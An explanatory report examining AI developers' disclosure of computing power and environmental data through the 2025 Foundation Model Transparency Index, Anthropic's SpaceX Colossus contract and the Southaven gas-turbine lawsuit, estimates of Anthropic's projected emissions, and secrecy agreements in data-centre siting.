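| Amount of computation including experiments | IBM, Writer |
| Length of training, in calendar time and chip-hours | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Number and type of chips | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Compute provider | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer, xAI |
| Energy used in training | IBM, Writer |
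| Carbon emitted in training | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Water used in training | IBM, Writer |
| Division of computing power among internal teams | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |

Nine of the 13 developers disclosed a compute provider, but seven of them named themselves because they train on their own machines. The other two, AI21 Labs and Writer, named outside suppliers (between them, AWS, Google Cloud and the smaller cloud company Lambda Labs). The companies that pass this indicator most easily are therefore those with no contractor to hide. xAI earned its only compute point by naming itself. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power, earned no compute points.

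Anthropic had publicly named Google Cloud and Amazon as suppliers. A developer with several suppliers must make a reasonable effort to describe how the hardware is divided among them, but Anthropic called that division confidential. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it was also unclear which company's machines had trained Claude Opus 4. The corresponding entry in CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed".

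Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the index's authors, reports that ten of the 13 developers disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, which covers energy, carbon and water. Anthropic said the figures were proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property, a reason it gave for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google cited the lack of an industry-standard method for reporting environmental impacts, and OpenAI gave no reason.

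IBM's figures, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, show how a developer can make such an estimate. Training its Granite 3.0 8B model took 832,102 chip-hours. IBM multiplied this by the 0.7 kilowatts that each chip draws, and by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads:

832,102 × 0.7 × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kilowatt-hours, or 757 megawatt-hours.

At a US average of 0.39 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this comes to about 295 tonnes. For water, IBM used a rate measured at its own data centre, 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour, which gives 2.1 million litres. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported 140 megawatt-hours, 55 tonnes and 28,000 litres, using general averages throughout. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company explains that its compute providers had not made information on cleaner energy sources available.

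Meta disclosed 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions for training its Llama 4 models. Its market-based figure was zero, because it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy.

IBM's full marks are limited evidence of what the largest developers could disclose. The computing equipment at OpenAI's Abilene campus, at the 824 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated, would use 757 megawatt-hours in about 55 minutes. IBM put the whole cost of its model at $10 million, so it had less to reveal to rivals than a company spending billions. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most opaque about the models thought to have used the most computation. They conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mainly on how much a company chooses to prioritise it. The difference in scale suggests that how much a company could lose by disclosing matters too.

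### One point for a name, one point for emissions

The 100 indicators count equally, at one point each. xAI earned a point because it trained Grok 3 on its own machines, and Meta earned one for reporting 1,999 tonnes of emissions. Every developer earned two points for publishing its terms of use and a log of changes to its model. If Anthropic had disclosed Claude 4's energy use, carbon emissions and water use, it would have gained three points and still finished 17 points behind AI21 Labs, which disclosed none of the three.

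A developer that depends on a compute provider for its environmental data can earn the three environmental points without publishing a figure, as long as it explains what information it lacks and why. The researchers adopted this approach partly because of conversations with companies, and the public at least learns which firm to ask. But it also lets a developer earn points with the excuse at the centre of Dye's model, that a firm never had the information. Writer earned a point by stating that it did not know the labour practices of any outside firms that supplied its human-generated data.

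The indicators also leave out most of what people living near a data centre would want to know. None covers the centre's location, who owns the building or the source of its power, so xAI's score would not change if it switched off its gas turbines in Memphis or doubled their number. The three environmental indicators cover only the final training run, which excludes the electricity a model uses to answer questions after its release.

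### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had given a year earlier. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation used for its model (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and the emissions (2 to 300 tonnes). The emissions range was too wide to be much use, but the energy range was fairly narrow. In 2025 the company gave none of these figures for its new model. It wrote instead that its compute providers had "active sustainability and carbon offset programs", and linked to pages by Google and Amazon.

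OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia chips, but a year later it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. It did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

Wan and colleagues link these retreats to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. These cases are the best evidence in the index that companies have become more secretive, because in each one a company stopped publishing a kind of information it used to publish.

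### How much of the fall is real

The fall in the average from 58 to 40.69 is weaker evidence because most of the indicators changed between the two editions. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. They also made several indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

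The researchers justify the changes by saying that some of the old criteria rewarded useless disclosures and that AI had changed since 2023. Stanford HAI mentions the new criteria in its report of the decline, but not in the headline.

The group of companies also changed, with nine developers appearing in both editions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. AI21 Labs lost fewer than 10. On average, the nine lost between 5 and 6 points, about a third of the headline fall. The rest of the fall comes from the change in the other companies scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5.

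The earlier rise has a similar weakness. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average of 37 for the first edition, in October 2023, when the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. For the second edition, companies could also earn points by publishing new information in their reports, which accounted for much of the jump to 58. The rise may therefore reflect the change in method as well as greater openness.

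Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 fall may have several causes. To control for them, they examined the same companies' answers on the nine unchanged indicators. They found longer, more standardised answers as well as cases of withdrawn disclosure, but they give examples rather than an average. The index therefore supports the claim that particular companies disclosed less in 2025, but it does not show how much transparency fell across the industry.

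### Scores reward effort

The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company that writes its own report can release facts that no outsider could find, and a company that refuses to write one may be more secretive anyway.

They tested the second explanation on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released code or terms of use, where writing a report should make little difference. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so a good part of the overall difference probably comes from the reports.

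Anthropic did not write a report, but its staff discussed the draft scores with the researchers at length, and it finished above four companies that did write one. Companies gained almost 10 points on average between the draft and final scores, and Google finished only 2 points ahead of Amazon, so the order of companies in the middle of the table should not be given much weight.

The 2025 index accepts that effort affects scores, and is partly meant to encourage it. There is some evidence that this works. Eight of the 13 developers now disclose the security measures that protect their models from theft, and some did so for the first time because of the index. The only change in conduct this shows is in what companies publish.

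The authors list the index's potential conflicts of interest. The Stanford centre and institute that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the index's leaders, took a job at Google in October 2025. The authors say that the partnerships did not affect the scoring and that they finalised the scores before Klyman started the job. They also publish each company's answers beside its scores, so readers can check how IBM reached 95.

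### Full marks for figures that do not fit

Another limit of the index is that companies do not have to prove their figures are right. The researchers award a point when a company discloses a figure in the right units and, for most quantities, explains how it arrived at that figure.

IBM reported training its model on 768 chips over 120 days. If the chips had run throughout, they would have totalled about 2.2 million chip-hours (768 × 120 × 24), but IBM reported 832,102. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for much of the time. IBM's answer doesn't explain the difference, but it still earned the points for both hardware and duration.

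Writer described its chips in one answer as a mixture of Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100, and in another as 512 H100s. It also reported 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 340,000 chip-hours, about five times as much computation per chip-hour as IBM measured on H100s. Writer's training may have been unusually efficient, but if its chips ran at the speed IBM measured, the run would have taken about 1.8 million chip-hours and Writer's energy estimate would be several times too low. The water figures are also hard to compare, because IBM's figure for water per kilowatt-hour is 14 times Writer's, and Writer calls its own estimate a lower bound.

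Neither company necessarily misled anyone, and their openness makes these checks possible. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's energy figure for mistakes, because OpenAI did not give one. But a point on the index does not mean that the researchers have confirmed a figure.

A high score also doesn't show that a company's emissions are low. Wan and colleagues treat transparency as a means to other social goals, not as a measure of whether companies meet them. Transparency rankings can also differ sharply depending on which documents they cover. Meta came ninth in the Stanford index, but according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranked it first among four large technology companies for environmental disclosure and Amazon last. He compared corporate environmental reports, not disclosures about a single model, and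 no company performed best on every measure.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so its scores describe models that are more than a year old. Wan and colleagues expected the 2026 edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data and penalties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They made no similar prediction for energy, carbon or water.

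## Anthropic's data-centre contracts: the Memphis site and an outside estimate of emissions

Anthropic earned none of the nine points for computing power in the 2025 index. In May 2026 it announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX had acquired the site that February together with xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. A civil-rights organisation was already suing xAI over the gas turbines that power its other Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, so the deal is a good test of whether naming a contractor has any practical effect.

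### Turbines across the state line

Colossus 2 is in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven, but most of its turbines are just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, explains that SpaceXAI brought in portable turbines because the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a one-year delay to a 1,000-megawatt site would cost at least $10 billion in revenue.

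In January 2026, xAI said it was running 27 turbines for Colossus 2 without air permits and argued that it did not need any. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number at 59. At least 57 were in Mississippi, and Reuters could not locate the other two, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026). Gaffney reports that Mississippi regulators had counted 69 at Southaven by July. Their combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts rivals that of the state's largest power plants.

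Reuters found its number in emails between Trinity Consultants, a firm acting for xAI, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. It obtained the emails through a public records request. The regulator therefore knew of about twice as many turbines as xAI had publicly acknowledged. People nearby could not easily count the turbines themselves, because black fabric covers the fence around the site, but they can hear them. Taylor Logsdon, who lives in the neighbouring district of Colonial Hills, doubts that her family could afford to move, though her children say the noise keeps them awake.

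### The dispute over permits

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit more than 100 short tons (about 91 tonnes) a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides needs a federal permit. Getting one involves extensive review and public comment, and can take years. In court filings, xAI and the Mississippi regulator argue that the Southaven turbines are exempt because they are mobile and will stay for less than a year.

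The NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 to stop the turbines and seek penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs dispute that the machines are mobile, since each weighs 200,000 pounds (about 91 tonnes) and is more than 100 feet long. The federal definition that DeSoto County News quotes describes a stationary turbine as one that is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function". That seems to cover a turbine that arrives on a trailer and then generates electricity in one spot, which would favour the plaintiffs.

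The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January that temporary turbines above the emissions threshold must have permits. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026), published in February, includes images of turbines still running at Southaven. But the EPA has since said it is considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units, so its position may soften.

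Mississippi permitted 41 permanent turbines at Southaven in March, three weeks after the state's only public hearing on the project. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) notes that the 59 temporary turbines are separate. It adds that Tennessee residents have no standing in Mississippi's permit process, even though some live within five miles of the turbines.

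xAI also challenged the NAACP's right to bring the case at all. It argued that the organisation cannot sue on its members' behalf, and that states have the main responsibility for applying federal air standards. It even argued that the part of the Clean Air Act that lets private parties sue polluters is unconstitutional, because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) notes that other companies have tried this argument, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear two such cases last year. In July xAI accused the NAACP of interfering with decisions that Congress had left to regulators, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

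The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that restricting the turbines could harm national security because Grok supports American military operations. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok is one of only four proprietary frontier models capable of national-security work.

In October the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the suit and then xAI's motion to dismiss it, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is one of two legal groups representing the NAACP. The rulings let the case continue but do not establish that xAI broke the law. Earthjustice's updates, which run to 30 October, include no decision on the NAACP's request to shut the turbines down while the case continues.

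### Calculated pollution and measured pollution

The best-known pollution figures for Southaven come from calculations. Reuters used the manufacturers' emissions profiles for 30 of the turbines there, which were in emails it obtained, and assumed that those turbines run all year at 80% of capacity, a level the EPA regards as typical for efficiency. Earthjustice gives its own figures for the 27 turbines in the lawsuit.

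| Potential emissions, tons a year | Reuters, 30 turbines | Earthjustice, 27 turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | Nearly 2,500 | More than 1,700 |
| Carbon monoxide | 4,000 | Up to 500 |
| Formaldehyde | 22 | 19 |

The two sets of figures agree closely on formaldehyde and fairly well on nitrogen oxides, but for carbon monoxide Reuters' figure is 133 tons per turbine and Earthjustice's is 19. Different machines or different assumptions about pollution controls might explain the gap. The nitrogen oxides alone are at least 17 times the permit threshold, so even a 50% error would leave them above it.

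Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Reuters that a plant with Southaven's estimated emissions would be among the 25 American gas plants that emit the most nitrogen oxides. He was comparing Southaven's potential emissions with the actual emissions of other plants, many of which may run for only part of the year. If the 30 turbines in the estimate ran half as much as Reuters assumed, they would emit about 1,250 tons. But the estimate leaves out more than half of the 69 turbines that the regulator later counted.

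The environmental health scientist Michael Cork also modelled the harm to health from the 41 permanent turbines, but not the temporary ones. Oil & Gas Watch reports that he put the damage at up to $44 million a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center announced the results in *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026), while xAI was still seeking its permit. The law center commissioned the study and also represents the NAACP in court.

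*We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, a TIME investigation (Chow, 2025), used data to link Colossus 1, the older site, to past surges of pollution in a historically Black part of Memphis.

The people around Southaven were already vulnerable. According to The Next Web, estimated asthma rates are higher than in the county as a whole in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of the turbines. About 94% of residents in the Tennessee part of that area are Black, compared with 52% across the county. These figures describe the people who would breathe the exhaust, but they are not evidence that the turbines caused anyone's asthma.

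### The contract, and the filing that revealed its price

Anthropic announced its agreement with SpaceX on 6 May 2026, the same day that the NAACP asked the court to shut down the turbines. Anthropic named the data centre and gave its capacity and number of chips, which was unusually specific for the company, but it did not mention the price or the source of the electricity. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the terms were undisclosed.

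The price came out two weeks later because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. American securities law requires a company doing this to describe its business and important contracts in a registration statement called a Form S-1. SpaceX stated in its S-1 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the total. An Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the monthly price to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

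SpaceX added more detail when it amended the filing in June. The programmer Willison (2026) had quoted the relevant passage from the original, so readers can compare the two versions.

| Document | New facts about the contract |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement, 6 May | Colossus 1; more than 300 megawatts; over 220,000 Nvidia chips |
| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month, less in May and June 2026; capacity at Colossus 2 as well; either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
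| SpaceX's amended S-1, 1 June | About 325,000 chips in total; the right to leave begins only after three months |

The mention of Colossus 2 was the most important new fact for people in Southaven, because the turbines in the lawsuit power that site. Anthropic had announced a deal only for Colossus 1, so on 6 May it could have said that it was renting a different building from the one in dispute, but it could no longer say so after 20 May. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic's Tom Brown also announced the expansion to Colossus 2 on X, so the disclosure did not come only from SpaceX. The roughly 105,000 extra chips in the June filing are presumably at Colossus 2, but neither company has given a breakdown.

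A securities filing is written for investors, so it discloses what they might want to know. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the passage on Anthropic covers chips, storage, networking and intellectual property, but not the turbines. Even investors may be told less than the company first drafted. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an earlier draft put the cost of building the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. SpaceX removed that figure and told investors only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

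### What critics said, and what happened at the site

The climate writer Ketan Joshi attacked the deal within a week in *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all* (Joshi, 2026). He wrote that it was the first time Anthropic had disclosed anything close to meaningful information about its energy use and the data centres that run Claude. He estimated that new turbines would raise Colossus 2's annual greenhouse gas emissions from 3.1 million to about 5.1 million tonnes. He assumed that Colossus 2 would be for Grok, since SpaceX had not yet published its filing.

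In November the campaign group Climate Power went further with a statement titled *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026). The headline is based on the group's own tracker of air pollution from data centres, but the statement contains no tonnages. It also does not explain which company's total includes the emissions from a turbine that powers SpaceX's chips while Anthropic uses them, and the comparison depends heavily on that choice.

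Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the criticism of the turbines. In its May announcement, it repeated its February pledge on consumers' electricity prices. It has also said on its infrastructure page that it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power to its energy mix. Neither statement deals with nitrogen oxides in Southaven.

The number of turbines at the site rose after Anthropic's announcement. The lawsuit listed 27 in April. In mid-May the journalist Molly Taft reported, citing emails between xAI and its regulators, that the company appeared to have added more than 500 megawatts of unpermitted turbines within weeks. The counts of 59 and 69 followed in July. xAI was expanding anyway, so the publicity probably did not cause the growth, but there is no sign that the publicity slowed it.

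This is what the action cycle would predict. Neighbours already knew who ran the turbines, and learning Anthropic's name gave them no new legal rights. The lawsuit began before the announcement and does not depend on who rents the chips. The announcement did give critics a second company to criticise, one that cares more about being seen as responsible.

Anthropic may also have more influence over SpaceX than the neighbours do, and the public knows this only because of the filing. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX's whole AI business had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so Anthropic's rent would more than cover a loss of that size. Because Anthropic pays this much and can leave on 90 days' notice, it could ask for permits or better pollution controls as a condition of staying. It has not said whether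 it has done so.

That influence is limited. Anthropic made the deal because it was short of computing power, and SpaceX has other customers. Google has also contracted for SpaceX capacity, according to capefearadvisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, so anyone who asks Anthropic about the turbines has reason to ask Google too. In a post that Ji quotes, Musk wrote that Colossus 1 was available because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. If so, Anthropic's arrival did not push Grok's training onto the disputed turbines, although its rent may help pay for more of them.

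### From contracts to tonnes of carbon dioxide

Memphis is a small part of what Anthropic has contracted. In November 2026 the Better Data Center Project tried to estimate the carbon emissions of every American site it could connect to the company.

The group based its emissions estimate on its map of Anthropic's contracts, which total 15 gigawatts according to The Information. It could not match 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts (36% to 61%) to a site, so the estimate covers only the remaining 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts.

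The group then matched the sites to power plants. About 2.5 gigawatts will come from gas turbines and engines on site, and 80% of that capacity uses simple designs that waste more fuel than a modern gas plant. The rest will come from the grid, where the group counted the plants it expects to increase their output when the data centres switch on. By this method, gas would supply about 87% of Anthropic's electricity in 2028 and coal 11%.

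The last step was to turn electricity into emissions. The group put the average at 1,033 to 1,076 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour, and total emissions in 2028 at 17 to 38 million tonnes, with a middle case of 32 million. The middle case is easy to reproduce. If 9.6 gigawatts of data centres draw 80% of their full power on average, they use

9,600 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 67.3 million megawatt-hours a year.

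At 1,050 pounds per megawatt-hour, and 2,205 pounds to the tonne, that gives

67.3 million × 1,050 ÷ 2,205 ≈ 32 million tonnes.

The same calculation gives 17 million tonnes for 5.9 gigawatts at 69% of full power, and 38 million for 9.6 gigawatts at 95%. The group attributes its range to uncertainty about Anthropic's average power use, which depends on cooling and on how heavily the chips are used. Anthropic and its landlords will have meter readings once the sites are running, so they could narrow the range a good deal by publishing the average power use of each site.

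The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers may finish some sites late or never, which would lower the 2028 total. But the 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts missing from the estimate would also need electricity, which would raise the total. If all 15 gigawatts ran under the middle case's assumptions, the total would be about 50 million tonnes.

### Which power plants to count

The estimate depends heavily on using the emissions rate for marginal plants, the ones that meet added demand, which is 1,050 pounds per megawatt-hour. At the US grid average of 767 pounds, the same 67.3 million megawatt-hours would produce about 23 million tonnes. That is roughly 9 million tonnes, or more than a quarter, below the middle case.

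A small imaginary grid shows why the two methods differ. Suppose customers need 1,000 megawatts. Nuclear, wind and solar plants supply 400 and cannot produce more, and gas plants supply the other 600 and emit 900 pounds per megawatt-hour. A new data centre then adds 100 megawatts of demand. Only the gas plants can respond, so every megawatt-hour the data centre uses adds 900 pounds of emissions. But if all 1,100 megawatts share the grid's emissions equally, the data centre's rate is

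700 × 900 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 573 pounds.

The marginal figure estimates how much more carbon dioxide power plants emit because the data centre was built. It is the better figure for a government deciding whether to approve one. The Better Data Center Project argues that Anthropic has made no commitments to new renewable power in the United States, so fossil-fuel plants will meet its new demand in the short term. The group found Anthropic commitments to renewables only in Norway and Canada.

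One objection to marginal figures is that they can add up to more than actual emissions. If every customer on the imaginary grid reported 900 pounds, their total would be 57% higher than what the gas plants emit. A hospital that has been on the grid for decades could also ask why it is assigned the average rate while a new customer is assigned the gas plants' rate. The average is fairer and harder to dispute when dividing a known total among companies.

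In the short run, extra demand for electricity makes existing plants burn more fuel. Over a lease of 15 years or more, it also affects what power companies build, which could be wind and solar farms. The Better Data Center Project limits its claim to the near term, but it also gives some evidence about construction, citing 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants under development for American grids, due in large part to data centres.

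The dispute concerns only grid electricity. About a quarter of the power will come from on-site gas, and those emissions are the same however one counts the grid's. The group found that most of Anthropic's sites are in regions that rely mainly on coal and gas, so the national average is a poor guide to them, and 23 million tonnes is probably too low even for someone who prefers averages. The natural figure to compare with the group's would be a location-based total, which uses each site's regional grid, but Anthropic has not published one.

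### Comparing Anthropic with other companies

The Better Data Center Project says Anthropic's emissions in 2028 could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. The three companies' latest location-based emissions from purchased electricity are 15, 12 and 5.9 million tonnes, a total of 32.9 million. The middle estimate for Anthropic is slightly below that, so its emissions would exceed the total only in the upper part of the estimated range.

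The comparison is also uneven. It sets a forecast for 2028 against figures from about 2025, though the other three companies are also growing fast. Their totals use average grid emissions, while Anthropic's uses emissions from marginal plants and includes gas burned on site. Some electricity could be counted in both Anthropic's total and the others', since Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Microsoft. A comparison with California's power plants, which emitted 31.1 million tonnes in 2024, gives a better sense of scale because it does not imply a ranking of AI companies.

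Anthropic's emissions per unit of electricity do not look unusual. The group puts the rate at Anthropic's sites 35% above the national average, while Guidi and colleagues found that the rate at large American data centres was 52% above it. The two studies use different methods and years, so the gap between them means little. But both suggest that high-carbon electricity is a problem for the whole industry, and that Anthropic stands out in the November estimate because of how much power it has contracted.

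OpenAI would be the most useful comparison because it also rents most of its computing power, but no equivalent estimate of its emissions appears to exist. Joshi has made estimates for xAI's sites. The Better Data Center Project's choice of Anthropic as a case study does not establish that Anthropic is the worst developer. Google, Microsoft and Meta report company-wide totals, and Anthropic could answer the estimate of its emissions by doing the same.

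### When someone else owns the building

Responsibility is harder to assign when the company that uses the power owns neither the building nor the generators. Anthropic is moving further toward this arrangement with Theseus Infrastructure, its venture with Macquarie and GIC. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the investors will supply most of the equity for each project while Anthropic pays rent. Other companies do the same on a larger scale. According to Dina, Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will never own, and Meta has moved $279 billion of data-centre leases off its balance sheet.

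Anthropic would find it hard to disclaim the emissions from the data centres that Theseus will build, because each will be built for Anthropic alone and fitted to its needs. Without Anthropic, there would be no buildings and no demand for power. The landlord could also be considered responsible, since a landlord usually holds the permits and can switch the generators off. The case for holding Anthropic responsible is weaker at Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own use two years before Anthropic arrived. It is fair to ask Anthropic about the pollution that continues while it rents the site, but not about how the site began.

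In its February 2026 pledge on electricity prices, Anthropic similarly distinguishes data centres developed for it from existing ones where it leases capacity. For sites developed for it, Anthropic will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, including the share other customers would normally pay. It will work to bring new power generation online to match its needs and, where that is not ready, will estimate how much its demand raises prices and cover the increase.

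Anthropic's commitment on electricity prices is stronger for the Theseus sites. When the venture began, Anthropic committed to covering any increase in consumers' electricity prices from its facilities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026). The commitment appears weaker for Colossus 1 and 2, because both were running before Anthropic signed. Residents near a Theseus site will still have trouble checking the promise, because the sites remain unnamed and Anthropic set no schedule in February for publishing what it pays or where.

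The pledge is also about prices, but Southaven's main complaints are about air and noise. An off-grid turbine needs no new transmission line and keeps the data centre from competing with households for grid power. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise on bills by burning more gas on site, which would make the air worse for the neighbours. Its commitment to bring new generation online does not specify clean generation. Anthropic promises to address environmental impacts, but the only example it gives is water-efficient cooling.

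The Financial Times reported in late 2026 that Anthropic had bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of heavy-duty gas generators for $3.4 billion. That is nearly as much capacity as all the temporary turbines at Southaven. Because Anthropic is the buyer this time, it can no longer leave every decision about power to its landlords.

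## Secrecy agreements with local governments, and the moves to end them

Memphis residents learned about xAI's first Colossus data centre only weeks before it began operating, according to Noël's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, a paper for the campaign group Public Citizen. Some officials knew earlier but had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). In Virginia, Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 data-centre projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The AI Now Institute gives the same numbers but counts localities, not projects.

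### How a project stays anonymous

Data-centre developers often ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they first meet. In *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, Huangpu (2026) reports that Talen Energy told the supervisors of Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, that they would have to sign one before it would meet them. One supervisor, Craig High, refused, and found out months later that Talen was planning a data centre.

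Officials who sign secrecy agreements may not know what they have promised to withhold. Huangpu reports at least eight such agreements in Pennsylvania, most of which did not specify what counted as confidential. Amazon's NDA with Rick Siger, a member of the governor's cabinet, covers anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential", wording so broad that a cautious official would stay silent about nearly everything.

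An NDA can also keep an official quiet even if it has no legal force. Larry Padora, who chairs the Schuylkill County commissioners, signed one after his solicitor advised that the state's open-records law made it unenforceable. The only secret he learned was that Amazon would use the site, but he still did not mention Amazon until after the announcement.

Technology companies often act through holding companies whose names do not reveal the owner. Meta has used one called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Code names in the paperwork also conceal the owner. In Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, the developer Applied Digital's non-disclosure agreements referred to "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". At least five state senators signed them, as did every member of the development board that negotiated the deal. The board approved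 the $3.6 billion campus on 23 April 2026, in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives told residents that an environmental study had found negligible impact, but said they would not release the study.

Sometimes a developer does not name the tenant because it has not chosen one yet. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed data centre of 1.4 million square feet told supervisors that several companies were interested and that the developer would partner with one of them if the township approved the site. He said he was "not at liberty to disclose" their names. A ban on NDAs would not reveal a tenant who has not been chosen, so Noël proposes requiring developers who build without a tenant to disclose the operator as soon as possible.

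### Two years in Beaver Dam

Meta is building a $1 billion data centre on 520 acres in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 people. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* traces how the project advanced.

| Date | Step | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | The city's development corporation signs an NDA with Balloonist LLC | Nothing: the NDA covers even "the existence of the project" |
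| July 2024 | The city council votes 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with Degas LLC | The agenda and minutes do not mention a data centre |
| November 2024 | The council creates a special tax district to help fund the development | The agreement mentions a data centre, but the agenda and minutes do not |
| February 2025 | The development corporation announces a "potential data center project" | The purpose, but not the company |
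| April 2025 | A news report names Meta as the likely company | Meta's probable role |
| December 2025 | Meta confirms its involvement on Facebook | The company's name |

The council held both votes within a year of the NDA, and Meta confirmed its involvement a year after the second vote. The first reply to Meta's post was from a resident, who wrote that they "would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this".

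Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, said that the city had been as transparent as it could. Officials had identified the site for a major development as early as 2019, and for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the data centre would go ahead. That uncertainty was a fair reason for silence in December 2023, but a weaker one once the council was voting on agreements. Even Tricia Braun, who heads the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, says that the public should hear of a proposal when it is ready for elected officials to consider approving it. By her standard, Beaver Dam should have announced the data centre by July 2024, seven months before it did.

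### How outsiders find the sites

Anyone can download lists of the power plants waiting to connect to the grid, but no such list exists for data centres. Three people at Cleanview spent most of a summer building one, which covers more than 500 planned projects.

Cleanview started with environmental permits. Nearly every data centre has diesel generators for power cuts, and the operator often needs a state permit to run them. Virginia publishes its air permits for data centres, and Texas and California have searchable archives. In the Texas files, Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. A permit also led the researchers to the developer's website, which might advertise another 20 projects. For listed companies, they used investor presentations and securities filings, which often gave the megawatts and timing of each phase. They then searched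 local news for other projects in the same city or county, since a reporter might have covered a zoning meeting.

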